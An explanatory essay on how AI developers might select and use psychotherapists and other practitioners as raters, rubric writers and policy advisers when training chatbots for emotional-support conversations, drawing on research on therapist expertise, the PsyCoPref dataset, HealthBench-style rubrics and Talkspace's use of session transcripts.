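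In 1992, the psychologist Lambert began developing a questionnaire for tracking clients. He wanted it to predict failure before clients left, so that therapists could still change course (Lambert, 2015). Follow-up after therapy ends is even rarer. Few therapists ever get an assessment of how clients are doing six months or a year later, according to *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Tracey, Wampold and colleagues, 2015).

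### Therapists' results over the years

The same group had already caused an argument in their field with *Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Tracey, Wampold and colleagues, 2014), in which they agreed that it was reasonable to call psychotherapy a profession without any expertise. They meant that therapists who have practised longer don't make better decisions or get better results, not that therapy doesn't work. They allow that some individual therapists may be experts.

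The most direct evidence comes from the counselling centre of a large American university, where patients filled in Lambert's questionnaire before every session. The questionnaire has 45 items about symptoms, relationships and coping with work or study. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) used 18 years of these records to follow 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. The centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free slot, so it is unlikely that the experienced therapists simply got the hardest cases.

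The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as patients do in clinical trials. However, the improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations for each year of a therapist's experience. The researchers estimate that this amounts to one fewer success among 148 patients each year, which is too small a decline for patients to worry about. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a yearly loss of 0.021 to a yearly loss of 0.004, so it excludes an average gain. The result held when the researchers accounted for how distressed patients were at the start and how many sessions they had.

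The trend pointed upwards for 67 of the 170 therapists. They may not all have improved, because half the therapists in the records had 19 patients or fewer, and a line through so few cases will often slope upwards by chance.

Therapists did get better at one thing. As the years passed, slightly fewer of their patients left after one or two sessions, with the odds falling by about 2% a year, though the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers measured experience by patients seen instead of years. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would lead one to expect this improvement, because therapists find out quickly and clearly when a patient stops coming. The finding also slightly complicates the case for practitioners, since return visits are one of the signals that make people distrust chatbots trained on users' behaviour. Therapists have a better reason to value return visits,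 however, as therapy can't help someone who doesn't come back.

Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does Practice Really Make Perfect?*, repeated the study at a German university clinic with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients. Experience largely made no difference to symptoms, recovery or whether patients left treatment early. There were preliminary signs that experienced therapists needed fewer sessions to reach the same results. If that holds up, working more efficiently is a real skill that experienced therapists have, and it would save money for anyone who pays by the session.

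Goldberg and colleagues found no sign that therapists early in their careers improved more than those who arrived with long experience, though therapists may still learn most of what they need during training and then level off, as drivers do. Neither study included untrained people, so neither can show whether training is better than none. Goldberg and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Stein and Lambert in which more experienced therapists had modestly better results and had fewer clients drop out, but more recent comparisons have mostly found that experienced therapists have no advantage over trainees.

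Perhaps the therapists lacked proper feedback. Those in the American study could look up their patients' scores at any time and use them as they saw fit, so access alone evidently wasn't enough. Another 2016 study, by Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues, followed therapists with a clearer feedback system and suggests that they can improve with experience. Tracey and colleagues cite a finding by Chow and colleagues that the time therapists spent deliberately working on their skills predicted their clients' results, but their years of experience did not. This evidence suggests that therapists can learn from practice, but that ordinary practice doesn't teach them much about how their clients will fare.

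### Noticing when a client is getting worse

If experience taught therapists to understand people, they should notice which clients are getting worse. Lambert said in a presidential address that even in trials with carefully selected and closely supervised therapists, 35% to 40% of patients get no benefit and perhaps 5% to 10% get worse.

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), by Hannan and colleagues, compared clinicians' predictions with rules that checked a client's questionnaire scores against expected progress. The clinicians rarely predicted correctly which clients would fail to benefit. With the rules, the researchers identified every client who ended therapy worse off, 85% of them by the third session.

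A rule that flagged every client would also have a perfect detection rate, so judging the rules requires knowing how many clients they flagged wrongly. The clinicians' optimism is understandable. If 8% of clients get worse, a therapist who predicts that none of hers will is right 92% of the time, and she has little reason to notice that she misses every client who does get worse.

Predicting decline is hard, and therapists can also fail to record it after it has happened. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2009) examined therapists' notes from 70 sessions at a university counselling centre in which the client's questionnaire score was clearly worse than at intake. Only 15 of the notes recorded that the client was worse, and two recorded an improvement. The study also examined 41 cases in which the score had worsened from one session to the next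 by at least twice the change that counts as reliable. Therapists recorded a decline in 13 of them.

Therapists may notice something and not write it down, so these figures probably understate what they saw. The study also used a questionnaire to decide who had got worse, and a client's answers can reflect a bad morning. It is still hard to attribute 28 of the 41 notes to these two problems. Therapists seem able to use the information once they have it. Hatfield and colleagues describe studies by Lambert in which automatic alerts about clients who were doing badly led to better results for those clients.

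Rules and formulas also do well against clinicians in other kinds of prediction. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgement with statistical prediction. Statistical prediction did better in 63 studies, professionals did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Suicide attempts were among the outcomes for which statistics had the largest advantage, and developers often want clinicians' help most with conversations about suicide. But a clinician who can't predict who will attempt suicide may still be able to talk with someone who is thinking about it, which no formula in those studies could do.

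An experiment from 1970 is more encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model on practitioners' choices. Another psychologist named Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same profile. A reward model is also a formula fitted to people's judgements, so its scores could in principle be more consistent than the judgements of the practitioner who trained it. But this only removes her inconsistency, and the model will still reproduce any mistake she makes every time.

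Therapists' opinions of their own work are not much help in identifying good therapists. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study by Walfish and colleagues as evidence that therapists tend to overestimate how effective they are. They also describe a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt that they had developed professionally over their careers. Some of them surely had, but if a developer asked applicants how good they were, the answers would mostly reflect how the applicants felt about themselves.

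### Some therapists do get better results

Therapists can still differ in how good they are. Researchers measure this difference by the therapist effect, the share of the variation in clients' results that depends on which therapist they saw. It was about 1% at the American counselling centre. *Work involvement and work satisfaction of psychotherapists* (2022) cites Wampold and Brown's estimate of around 5%.

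Even these small shares can mean sizeable differences between therapists. Patients' improvement at the centre had a standard deviation of 1.10. The standard deviation of therapists' true averages is that figure multiplied by the square root of the therapist effect, so at 5% it is 1.10 × √0.05, or about 0.25. Patients of a therapist who is better than roughly five in six of her colleagues would then improve by 1.19 on average, and patients of one who is worse than five in six would improve by 0.69. The gap is about half of what the average patient gained from therapy. At 1%, the two averages would be 1.05 and 0.83, a difference that would still matter to someone choosing a therapist.

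The differences between therapists also seem to last. *Predicting Therapist Effectiveness From Their Own Practice-Based Evidence* covers 59 therapists and 3,540 clients, with results adjusted for how difficult the clients were. Therapists who had done exceptionally well were more likely to stay above average with their later clients. Tracey and colleagues mention a study by Baldwin, Wampold and Imel in which therapists with better results were also better at forming working relationships with clients. So some practitioners probably have a skill that others lack, but years of experience don't show which ones.

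Not everyone accepts clients' results as the measure of expertise. In a reply to Tracey and colleagues, the psychologists James Shanteau and David Weiss distinguished coherence, which is agreement with a profession's theories and common practice, from correspondence, which is agreement with facts outside the profession. They thought that psychotherapists would count as experts by coherence, and that this standard might suit psychotherapy. Tracey and colleagues disagree strongly. Shanteau and Weiss had themselves pointed out the weakness of such a standard, which is that an astrologer can follow every rule of astrology and still be no more accurate than anyone else.

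Other researchers prefer a wider definition, with many signs of expertise, including experience and therapists' assessments of themselves. One suggestion is that perhaps the top tenth of therapists are experts, but every group has a top tenth, even if none of its members help anyone. Rønnestad (2016) recalls in *Is Expertise in Psychotherapy a Useful Construct?* that the psychologist Clara Hill raised a more basic question at a 2015 conference, whether expertise is a useful idea for psychotherapy at all.

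The best case for a wider view is that much of what good therapists do is hard to put into words. Oddli, Halvorsen and Rønnestad (2014) open *Expertise Demonstrated* with a therapist who says, "I just let it flow naturally in the way we talk, I think." In their reply to Tracey and colleagues, they stress that experienced clinicians think about cases differently from beginners. Tracey and colleagues accept that this may be true but answer that nobody has linked the difference to better results.

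A developer who wants practitioners to know what is good for people needs their judgments to correspond to results, and Tracey and colleagues seem right about this. But the results in these studies are mostly questionnaire scores, which depend on the questions included. Lambert's questionnaire has the item "I have frequent arguments", and a woman who stops arguing with her sister because she never speaks to her again will probably appear to have improved on it. This is a reason to measure more things, but it doesn't justify trusting years of practice instead.

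### Four ways to choose raters

A developer recruiting practitioners to judge responses could ask for a licence, years of practice, a good reputation among peers, or evidence of performance, and each requirement would admit different people.

A licence shows that someone has completed supervised training and could lose the licence for serious misconduct. Licensed clinicians should know the danger signs of psychosis, and many know which drugs are unsafe together. Requiring a licence excludes most chaplains, peer supporters and trainees, and it doesn't identify the good clinicians among those who qualify. Keeping a licence may not require much work. In the state where Goldberg and colleagues did their study, therapists had to complete 24 hours of approved education every two years, about an hour a month.

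Years of practice are easy to check, which may be why so many job advertisements mention them. A ten-year minimum would exclude every gifted newcomer and, on the evidence above, would barely improve the quality of the remaining pool.

Reputation is a good guide to skill in some professions. Klein's fire commanders earn theirs from colleagues who stood beside them and saw how far the fire spread. Therapists work in private, so their colleagues know them mainly from conversation, lectures and books. In the University of Kansas' *Professor authors study examining idea that psychotherapy is a field without expertise* (2014), James Lichtenberg, one of Tracey's co-authors, contrasts therapists who have written books and earned their peers' recognition with others who are good but whose patients "don't tend to get better". Tracey and colleagues cite several studies in which therapists regarded as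 experts made no more accurate decisions than the rest. A developer who recruits by reputation will get people who write and speak well, and will miss less prominent counsellors whose clients recover.

Measured performance comes closest to what the developer wants to know, but it favours people who work where records are kept, and few chaplains or peer supporters work in such places. Comparisons are also unfair unless they allow for how ill the clients were.

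Suppose a developer needs five raters and has ten applicants. All the figures are invented, and improvement is measured in the same units as in Goldberg and colleagues' study.

| Applicant | Licensed | Years of practice | Recommendations from peers | Clients' average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, psychiatrist | Yes | 22 | 9 | 0.85 |
| Ben, psychologist | Yes | 15 | 7 | 0.80 |
| Chloe, psychologist | Yes | 9 | 3 | 1.10 |
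| Dev, social worker | Yes | 6 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Ella, counsellor | Yes | 3 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Farid, trainee psychologist | No | 2 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Grace, peer supporter | No | 8 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Hugo, chaplain | No | 19 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Ines, coach | No | 5 | 6 | 0.70 |
| Jonas, trainee counsellor | No | 1 | 0 | 1.08 |

A developer who requires a licence would hire Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ella, while one who picks the five people with the best results would hire Farid, Chloe, Jonas, Ella and Grace. Only Chloe and Ella are on both lists. Ana, Ben and Hugo rank in the top five by both years of experience and reputation, but not by results.

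Clients of the practitioners on the second list improved by 1.08 on average, and clients of the five licensed practitioners by 0.95. If each practitioner's figure is an average over 40 clients, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1.10, the figure has a standard error of 1.10/√40, or 0.17. Ten equally good practitioners would then produce a table with about as much variation as this one, so Farid's good results may be due to skill or to chance.

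How much to trust such a ranking depends on the number of clients, n, and the therapist effect, s. The share of the differences between practitioners' averages that reflects the practitioners, and not luck, is

n × s / (1 + (n - 1) × s)

With 40 clients each, this share is 0.68 if the therapist effect is 5% and 0.29 if it is 1%. Farid's average is 0.19 above that of the whole group, so the best guess of his real advantage is about 0.13 if the effect is 5% and 0.06 if it is 1%. To raise the share to 0.8, each applicant would need 76 clients at a therapist effect of 5%. At 1%, each would need 396, which is more than the 360 clients of the busiest therapist in Goldberg and colleagues' data.

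Ana's figure might instead be low because of the patients she treats. Psychiatrists often see people with severe illnesses that even a skilled practitioner can't clear up in two months, and these patients would lower her unadjusted average.

A quicker way to measure performance would be to give applicants a sample of the work, such as watching a recording of an angry or withdrawn client and saying how they would reply. Judges could then score the replies. Showing that the scores predict how real clients do is harder. Center for Healthy Minds' *Predicting the Effectiveness of Therapists* describes a project with that aim, in which researchers give therapists several behavioural and performance tasks and compare the results with how the therapists' patients do. If some of the tasks predict patients' results, clinics could use them to select staff, and a language model developer could use them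 too.

Until then, a developer probably has to use different tests for different topics. A licence seems a sensible minimum for conversations about psychosis, suicide or medication, because a rater who misses a dangerous error could help train it into the model. A licence adds little for a conversation about a quarrel between sisters, and requiring one would exclude Grace, who may have been through a family estrangement herself. Reputation and years of experience deserve much less weight than they usually get.

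### Reading a response is a different job

Even a perfect test of who helps people best would not be enough for a developer to choose raters, because rating replies is different work from therapy. A good therapist can choose when to ask a hard question, soften it with her tone of voice, and apologise the next week if it upset the client. A rater can do none of this. A therapist whose clients do well because he is warm and patient in person may have no special ability to judge which of two written replies is better for a stranger.

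Judging a reply may be easier than writing one. Kahneman and Klein note that when a great chess player sees a move that other grandmasters miss, the others can recognise that it is right once someone leads them through it. They make much the same point about a puzzle in which people look for one word that goes with three others, such as "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly find the answer, "sky", but everybody can see that it is right. Similarly, a mediocre counsellor might recognise an excellent reply that she could never have written.

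The comparison has an important limit, though, because chess players can play out the variations and anyone can check that "skylight" is a word, but nobody can tell from the page whether the woman will be glad that the model asked her what happened. According to Tracey and colleagues, even experts who watch whole therapy sessions and rate the therapist's competence generally can't predict the client's result.

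Rating also offers far worse conditions for learning than therapy does. A counsellor sees her client's face and sometimes sees the client again, while a rater might judge two thousand pairs of responses without finding out what happened to a single user. The developer may give the rater quick, clear feedback on how often she agreed with the other raters, but she will learn from it to agree with them.

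A developer could instead test applicants on the task itself, by showing them pairs of responses that real people had received and asking which had done more good. Picking correctly more often than chance would be evidence of expertise that a licence or reputation can't provide. To build the test, someone would first have to follow up with the people who received those responses to learn how they fared.

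## Ways of turning practitioners' judgement into training data

Developers can ask practitioners for several kinds of judgement. Marking the better of two responses takes a few minutes, and the choice can be used directly to train a reward model. Practitioners can also score a response against written criteria, write a better one, explain what is wrong with it, or help draft rules for the model to follow in all its responses. Some companies train on what therapists have already written to their clients. These methods preserve different parts of what a practitioner knows, and most large projects combine several of them.

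### Choosing between two responses

A practitioner who chooses the better of two responses doesn't have to put her reasons into words. This suits people whose skill is partly tacit, like nurses who could spot an infection before they could explain how they knew. Choices are also easier to compare across raters than scores are, since one psychologist's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3.

The resulting record shows only that she chose A. It doesn't show whether she thought A was far better or could hardly decide, or whether she chose it because it respected the woman's decision or because B's question sounded cold. A reward model can learn which feature mattered only from the other pairs in the data, and if the preferred responses also tend to be longer, it may learn to reward length.

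An example from Zhang and colleagues shows another loss. A client has feared that her family would kill her and has had panic attacks about a poisoned drinking fountain. She suspects that this is more than anxiety. The researchers prefer their own model's response to GPT-4o's for its deeper empathy and its detailed invitation to explore her fears. Her symptoms could be early signs of psychosis, yet neither response suggests that she see a doctor. Both models were playing a therapist mid-session, so a referral might have come later. But a rater who found both responses dangerously incomplete could only have recorded which one was better.

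One way to avoid forcing arbitrary choices is to allow ties. In *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), a project on synthetic therapy conversations, five experts could choose A, B or a draw. A draw covered both equally good and equally poor responses, so the label doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The researchers also had each expert fill in a depression questionnaire before rating, and anyone who scored 5 or more, the usual threshold for mild symptoms, had to stop until they felt better. This rule protects raters from upsetting material, but it will also exclude some people with current lived experience of depression.

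### PsyCoPref, where a model made the choices

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, PsyCoPref, appeared in the 2026 Findings volume of ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Counselling sessions are private, so the researchers gathered messages from seven public collections. They removed duplicates and messages of fewer than 100 or more than 1,000 characters, leaving 26,483 messages. About 2,400 of these concern family conflict, though a request as short as the woman's might have been too short to include.

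For each message, they drew four models at random from a pool of 20 and instructed each to answer as a professional psychotherapist. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the seven principles that the researchers had written with their expert co-authors, and the average of the seven scores became the answer's overall score. The two responses in the sister case might have received scores like these, which are invented:

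| Principle | A: writes the message | B: asks what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4 | 4 |
| Relevance to this client | 5 | 4 |
| Clarity and conciseness | 5 | 5 |
| Avoidance of harm | 4 | 5 |
| Help with self-exploration | 1 | 5 |
| Support for autonomy | 5 | 3 |
| Fit with readiness to change | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 4.00 | 4.29 |

B is four points ahead on self-exploration and two behind on autonomy, and practitioners might disagree about which matters more. Averaging the scores mostly cancels out these differences. Giving the qualities equal weight is itself a choice, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights should ideally suit the particular case. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), 335 people with lived experience ranked such qualities.

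The researchers then kept only pairs whose overall scores differed by at least 1, which would have excluded the sister case. Each message had four responses, which make six possible pairs, so the 23,192 training messages could have yielded 139,152 pairs. The researchers kept 34,329, about a quarter. For each of the 3,291 test messages, they paired only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and again discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 1. This removed 29% of the test messages and left 2,324 pairs.

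Filtering out response pairs with small gaps in GPT-4o's scores makes sense if those gaps are mostly noise. But it also removes pairs where two decent responses help in different ways, and a practitioner's judgement might be most useful for those pairs.

Practitioners wrote the principles but did not label any of the pairs. Two psychotherapists hired through the freelancing site Upwork checked 200 pairs, about one in 180, and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Their agreement is reassuring about pairs with a wide gap, but it is no evidence about close pairs, which the filter had already removed.

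The two reward models trained on PsyCoPref picked the higher-scoring response in about 98% of test pairs. The best general-purpose reward model in the comparison, which was much larger, did so in 87%, and a small one trained only on general preference data did so in 82%. PsyCoPref evidently adds something that general preference data lacks. But the models trained on it learned to predict how GPT-4o applies seven principles when the principles give a clear answer. A reward model could score 98% on this test and do no better than chance on cases like the sister's.

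In a comparison with 10,000 training pairs, a reward model trained only on PsyCoPref was right 74.5% of the time on a general test, against 88.8% for one trained on general data. A model trained on an even mixture of the two reached 89.6% on the same test and was almost as accurate on counselling as the PsyCoPref-only model.

The language model trained on these reward scores beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons, or 77% when the replies were of similar length. GPT-4o made the labels, judged the comparisons and wrote the opposing replies, and it was also one of the 20 models in the pool. Any bias towards its own style would have counted against the trained model, so that bias doesn't explain the win. A more serious problem is that the judge applied the same principles that had produced the labels. If GPT-4o rates effusive sympathy as empathy, both the training and the test will have rewarded effusive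 sympathy.

The psychotherapists' judgements are only a partial check, because they too were applying the seven principles. They compared 200 pairs of replies from the two models and clearly preferred the trained model's, although they found its replies less clear than GPT-4o's when there was no length limit. The researchers say that a therapist should review the model's replies before any client sees them.

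### Can a model stand in for a practitioner?

Cost is the obvious reason to let a model do the rating. GPT-4o scored about 106,000 responses. The psychotherapists earned roughly $60 an hour, so at five minutes a response, having one of them read every response once would have cost about $530,000. That would be difficult for a university team to afford, but not for a large developer.

Models now commonly do annotation that practitioners would otherwise do. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) used models to annotate emotional support on a large scale, and two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the responses as a check. Whether such checks are enough depends on how well models imitate practitioners, which general-purpose models don't always do well. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) compared several of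 these models with clinicians and found the models' ratings of safety and relevance unstable. A smaller model trained to match clinicians' ratings came closer to them.

A model's ratings can also depend heavily on which model the developer picks. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, built 880 raters by combining 11 open models with different instructions and answer formats, and had them judge the same 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in depression scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged as depressed moved by a median of 21 percentage points. These raters judged people rather than responses, so the figures don't carry over to preference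 data. Still, developers would be wise to check whether the same responses are still preferred when the instructions are reworded before training on one model's judgements.

In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric clinic for testing models, a model assesses each encounter and clinicians see only the cases where its confidence is low. Their choices between candidate assessments become training pairs. Clinicians therefore spend their time on roughly the sort of case that PsyCoPref discarded. The method works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, because clinicians never see the errors it makes with high confidence.

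### Scoring against a rubric

Practitioners can write down their standard once as a rubric, which other people or software can then apply to any number of responses. The largest example in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that builds on the same idea, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. *Medmarks* (2026) notes that most of the conversations are synthetic. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks whether the response meets it. The grader is usually another model, GPT-4.1.

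A rubric for the sister case might give 5 points for writing a message she could send, 4 for finding out what happened, and minus 6 for blaming the sister without evidence. Response A would then beat Response B by 5 to 4, but swapping the first two values would make B win. Practitioners who agree on every criterion can therefore still disagree about the winner, and the result depends on who sets the points.

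But the rubric has the advantage that it can score responses the practitioners never saw. Suppose a Response C drafts a short message and asks whether anything happened that the message should mention. C earns 9 points under either weighting, but practitioners choosing only between A and B could not have put it into the data.

Adding up points encourages longer responses, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) therefore uses the length-adjusted score from HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' own chats. Several minor strengths can also offset a serious omission in the total, unless the rubric penalises that omission. Graders still have to interpret each criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed most often about criteria on seeking context, which Response B tries to do.

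Developers can use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. For *ClinAlign* (2026), software drafted rubrics and physicians revised them. Models trained with the revised rubrics scored 1.7 and 4.1 points higher on two HealthBench measures than models trained with the drafts. Rubrics that software derived from general health principles did about as well as the physicians' revisions, and adding more medical questions raised both scores further. Physicians' corrections seem to help, but general principles may capture much of what they add. HealthBench consists of physicians' criteria, so these gains show that models learned to satisfy such criteria, not that patients would be healthier.

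Clinicians have also written rubrics for specific dangers. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes one for suicide risk. A model plays the user so that the whole evaluation can run without people.

### Writing the ideal response

A practitioner who dislikes both responses can write her own. The developer then trains the model to predict her text word by word, much as in its original training. This is the only way to add something no model would have produced, such as an unusually good question.

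Imitation also handles disagreement differently from DPO. If six practitioners write the woman's message and four write a question, a model that fits their answers perfectly will write a message 60% of the time. DPO, as in the earlier calculation, could turn the same split into odds of 58 to 1. Imitation preserves the minority response, but the model chooses between the two at random, regardless of what the user needs.

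Practitioners may also be better at judging answers than at writing them. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' and found that the physicians more often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context. *MDIA* (2026) reports that physicians' answers scored only 0.437 out of 1 on HealthBench Professional, but also warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models issues the benchmark. A polished, thorough answer may impress a panel more than it helps a patient. Even so, training a current model to imitate physicians' answers might make it worse by physicians' own standards.

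### Written critique

Asking practitioners what they noticed can turn up problems that nobody had thought to put in a rubric. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues collected such observations over 18 months for *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, a Brown University study. Seven peer counsellors wrote prompts telling various models to act as counsellors, tried them in 110 sessions with themselves as the clients, and discussed the results at weekly meetings. Three licensed psychologists reviewed another 27 sessions, which were simulated from public transcripts by having a model answer the client in place of the human counsellor. The researchers sorted the practitioners' comments under 41 headings, then reduced these to 15 ethical risks.

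Some risks, such as mishandling a client in crisis, are easy to foresee, but others are less obvious. The psychologists complained that long replies left the client no room and made the session feel like a lecture. One simulated client seemed to be imagining that her father wished she had never been born, and the psychologists thought the model's sympathy strengthened that belief. When a user from the Global South was torn between looking after herself and her family's values, the model talked about independence and personal boundaries. A model that drafts a farewell to a sister without asking any questions might make the same mistake.

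The practitioners also objected to phrases such as "I understand", which they called deceptive because a chatbot has no self that could understand anything. PsyCoPref's principles came from practitioners too, but the first is that a response should convey genuine empathy, and the reply its researchers praised in the poisoning case begins with "I can sense the immense distress". A developer who trained a model on data from both projects would be rewarding and penalising the same kind of phrase.

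The models in the study ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3 and are long out of date. The list shows what ten practitioners noticed, but not how often each problem occurs or whether human counsellors avoid it. Critiques also have to be converted into a form that a model can learn from. A complaint about long replies easily becomes a rule about length, but "dismisses lived experience" is harder to convert because whoever applies it must first recognise which parts of a client's life matter.

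### Drafting the policy

A developer can apply a written policy to every conversation, so a practitioner who changes one sentence of it may have more influence than one who rates a thousand responses. OpenAI asks practitioners to help with its policy and to provide most of the other kinds of judgement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in its Global Physician Network had helped with this work. Each did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal responses, analysing models' responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and giving general advice.

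OpenAI also writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how the model should and shouldn't behave in them. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies. The work covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the model.

The sister case falls under none of these. But OpenAI had also stated explicitly in its Model Spec, its published rules for models, that a model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. A practitioner who prefers Response B could cite this rule because the user's relationship with the sister is a real-world one, but a practitioner who prefers Response A could cite it too, because respecting a relationship may include respecting a decision to end it. Interpreting the rule in each case therefore requires the judgement it was meant to replace.

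To test the updated GPT-5, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, though they did not always agree. They found that it gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in conversations about severe symptoms such as psychosis, 42% fewer for emotional reliance and 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm. The reductions are relative, and the post does not include the underlying rates, so a 39% fall could be from 50% of responses to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. Those rates would not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI picked the conversations for their difficulty.

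OpenAI's automated tests, which check responses against the taxonomies, gave different results. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the share of responses that broke the rules fell from 73% to 8% for severe symptoms, from 50% to 3% for emotional reliance, and from 23% to 9% for suicide and self-harm. In relative terms, suicide and self-harm improved least on the automated tests but most in the clinicians' ratings. This may be because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. The taxonomies also guided the training, so a high score on the automated tests partly shows that the model learned OpenAI's rules. Clinicians' ratings are a better check on whether those rules are good, provided the clinicians used their own judgement rather than the taxonomies.

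OpenAI's post does not explain which of these the clinicians did, or how their work enters training. OpenAI might train the model on the ideal responses and use the ratings for a reward model. Or it might use both only to refine the taxonomies, in which case a psychologist's rating would have no effect until someone at the company turned it into a rule. The post also doesn't include the taxonomies themselves, or say how many clinicians rated each response and who decided when they disagreed.

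OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes that record warning signs for use in later conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write such a note and how long it should remain in use. On tests spanning several conversations, safe responses rose by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These figures come from internal evaluations, not clinicians' ratings.

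The following month, OpenAI reported that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses to health questions, or about 2,700 for each of the roughly 260 physicians in its network. The company says it turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. This is its clearest account of how it uses the physicians' judgements, but it concerns health in general and describes how OpenAI measures its models rather than how it trains them.

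The International Association for Suicide Prevention is convening clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts to advise Anthropic on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide. Anthropic says the advice will inform both training and evaluation. In guidance for outside researchers who build tests of users' wellbeing, Anthropic asks them to compare model graders with human experts, report how closely they agree, and involve experts particularly on cases near the border between pass and fail. It also wants the tests to penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers, which matters if clinicians tend to be cautious.

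### Transcripts of real sessions

Transcripts of real therapy include the client's replies, so a developer can see whether a question led the client to open up or change the subject. If the client's symptom scores are also on file, the developer can look for the messages that came before an improvement. Talkspace, an American company that offers therapy by text and video, has a large collection of these transcripts. Its chief executive told investors that it held 140 million messages and 6.2 million assessments, according to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court*.

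In June 2026 Talkspace launched a chatbot called Tee, which it introduced as a model "developed by mental health experts" (Talkspace, 2026). According to *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, Talkspace says it trained Tee on its database of messages between therapists and clients, among other information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the total at about 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes.

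Transcripts show what therapists said, but not the alternatives they rejected. To make preference data from them, a developer would have to generate an alternative to each message and assume that the therapist's was better. OpenAI's comparison with physicians casts doubt on that assumption. Training on every therapist's messages also teaches a model to write like the average therapist rather than like those whose clients do best. Some good messages work only because of who sent them. For example, "Let's come back to this on Thursday" can reassure a client when a therapist says it, but it doesn't help coming from a chatbot that won't remember the conversation.

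The larger problem is privacy. When a nurse practitioner sued her former employer for pregnancy discrimination, the employer's lawyers subpoenaed her messages with a Talkspace therapist about her marriage and money. Talkspace told Proof News that it had not produced the transcripts and that only the client could have disclosed them. Even if that is right, there was a word-for-word record for lawyers to demand, whereas most therapists keep only brief notes.

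Talkspace says the data it trained on were anonymised and that users had consented. Users consent by accepting a privacy policy that lets the company use their communications to develop new products. According to Proof News, Europeans can opt out of some processing, while Americans can ask for deletion but have no comparable opt-out. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the outlet that anonymised records are easy to re-identify. Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026) gives Tee's users some extra protection by barring outside AI providers from training on their chats, but Talkspace may still disclose data in response to a subpoena.

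Better consent is possible, since the clients and counsellors in the transcripts that Iftikhar and colleagues used had agreed to anonymised publication. But if the woman in the sister case told a therapist about twenty years of quarrels, the transcript would also describe her sister, who had not been asked for consent.

### Collecting judgements on the sister case

To learn as much as possible from practitioners about this one request, a developer would first have to supply some of the history that, as Jafari and colleagues point out, clinicians normally have. The developer could prepare three versions of the conversation: one with only the request, one in which the woman has already mentioned that her sister twice emptied their mother's bank account, and one in which she has mentioned that the quarrel happened yesterday evening after thirty years of friendship. These details must be in the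 model's input. If only the raters knew about the bank account, the model would be trained to prefer A with nothing in its input to distinguish the cases where A is right.

A small group of raters can hide disagreement among practitioners or measure it imprecisely. Suppose that 60% of all practitioners would prefer A. Two raters picked at random would agree with each other 52% of the time, and the developer might conclude that the case was easy. Three raters would be unanimous 28% of the time, and five 9% of the time. Ten would almost never be unanimous, but a result of six to four would be compatible with anything from about 26% to 88% of practitioners preferring A. With 30 raters and the same proportions, the range would be about 41% to 77%.

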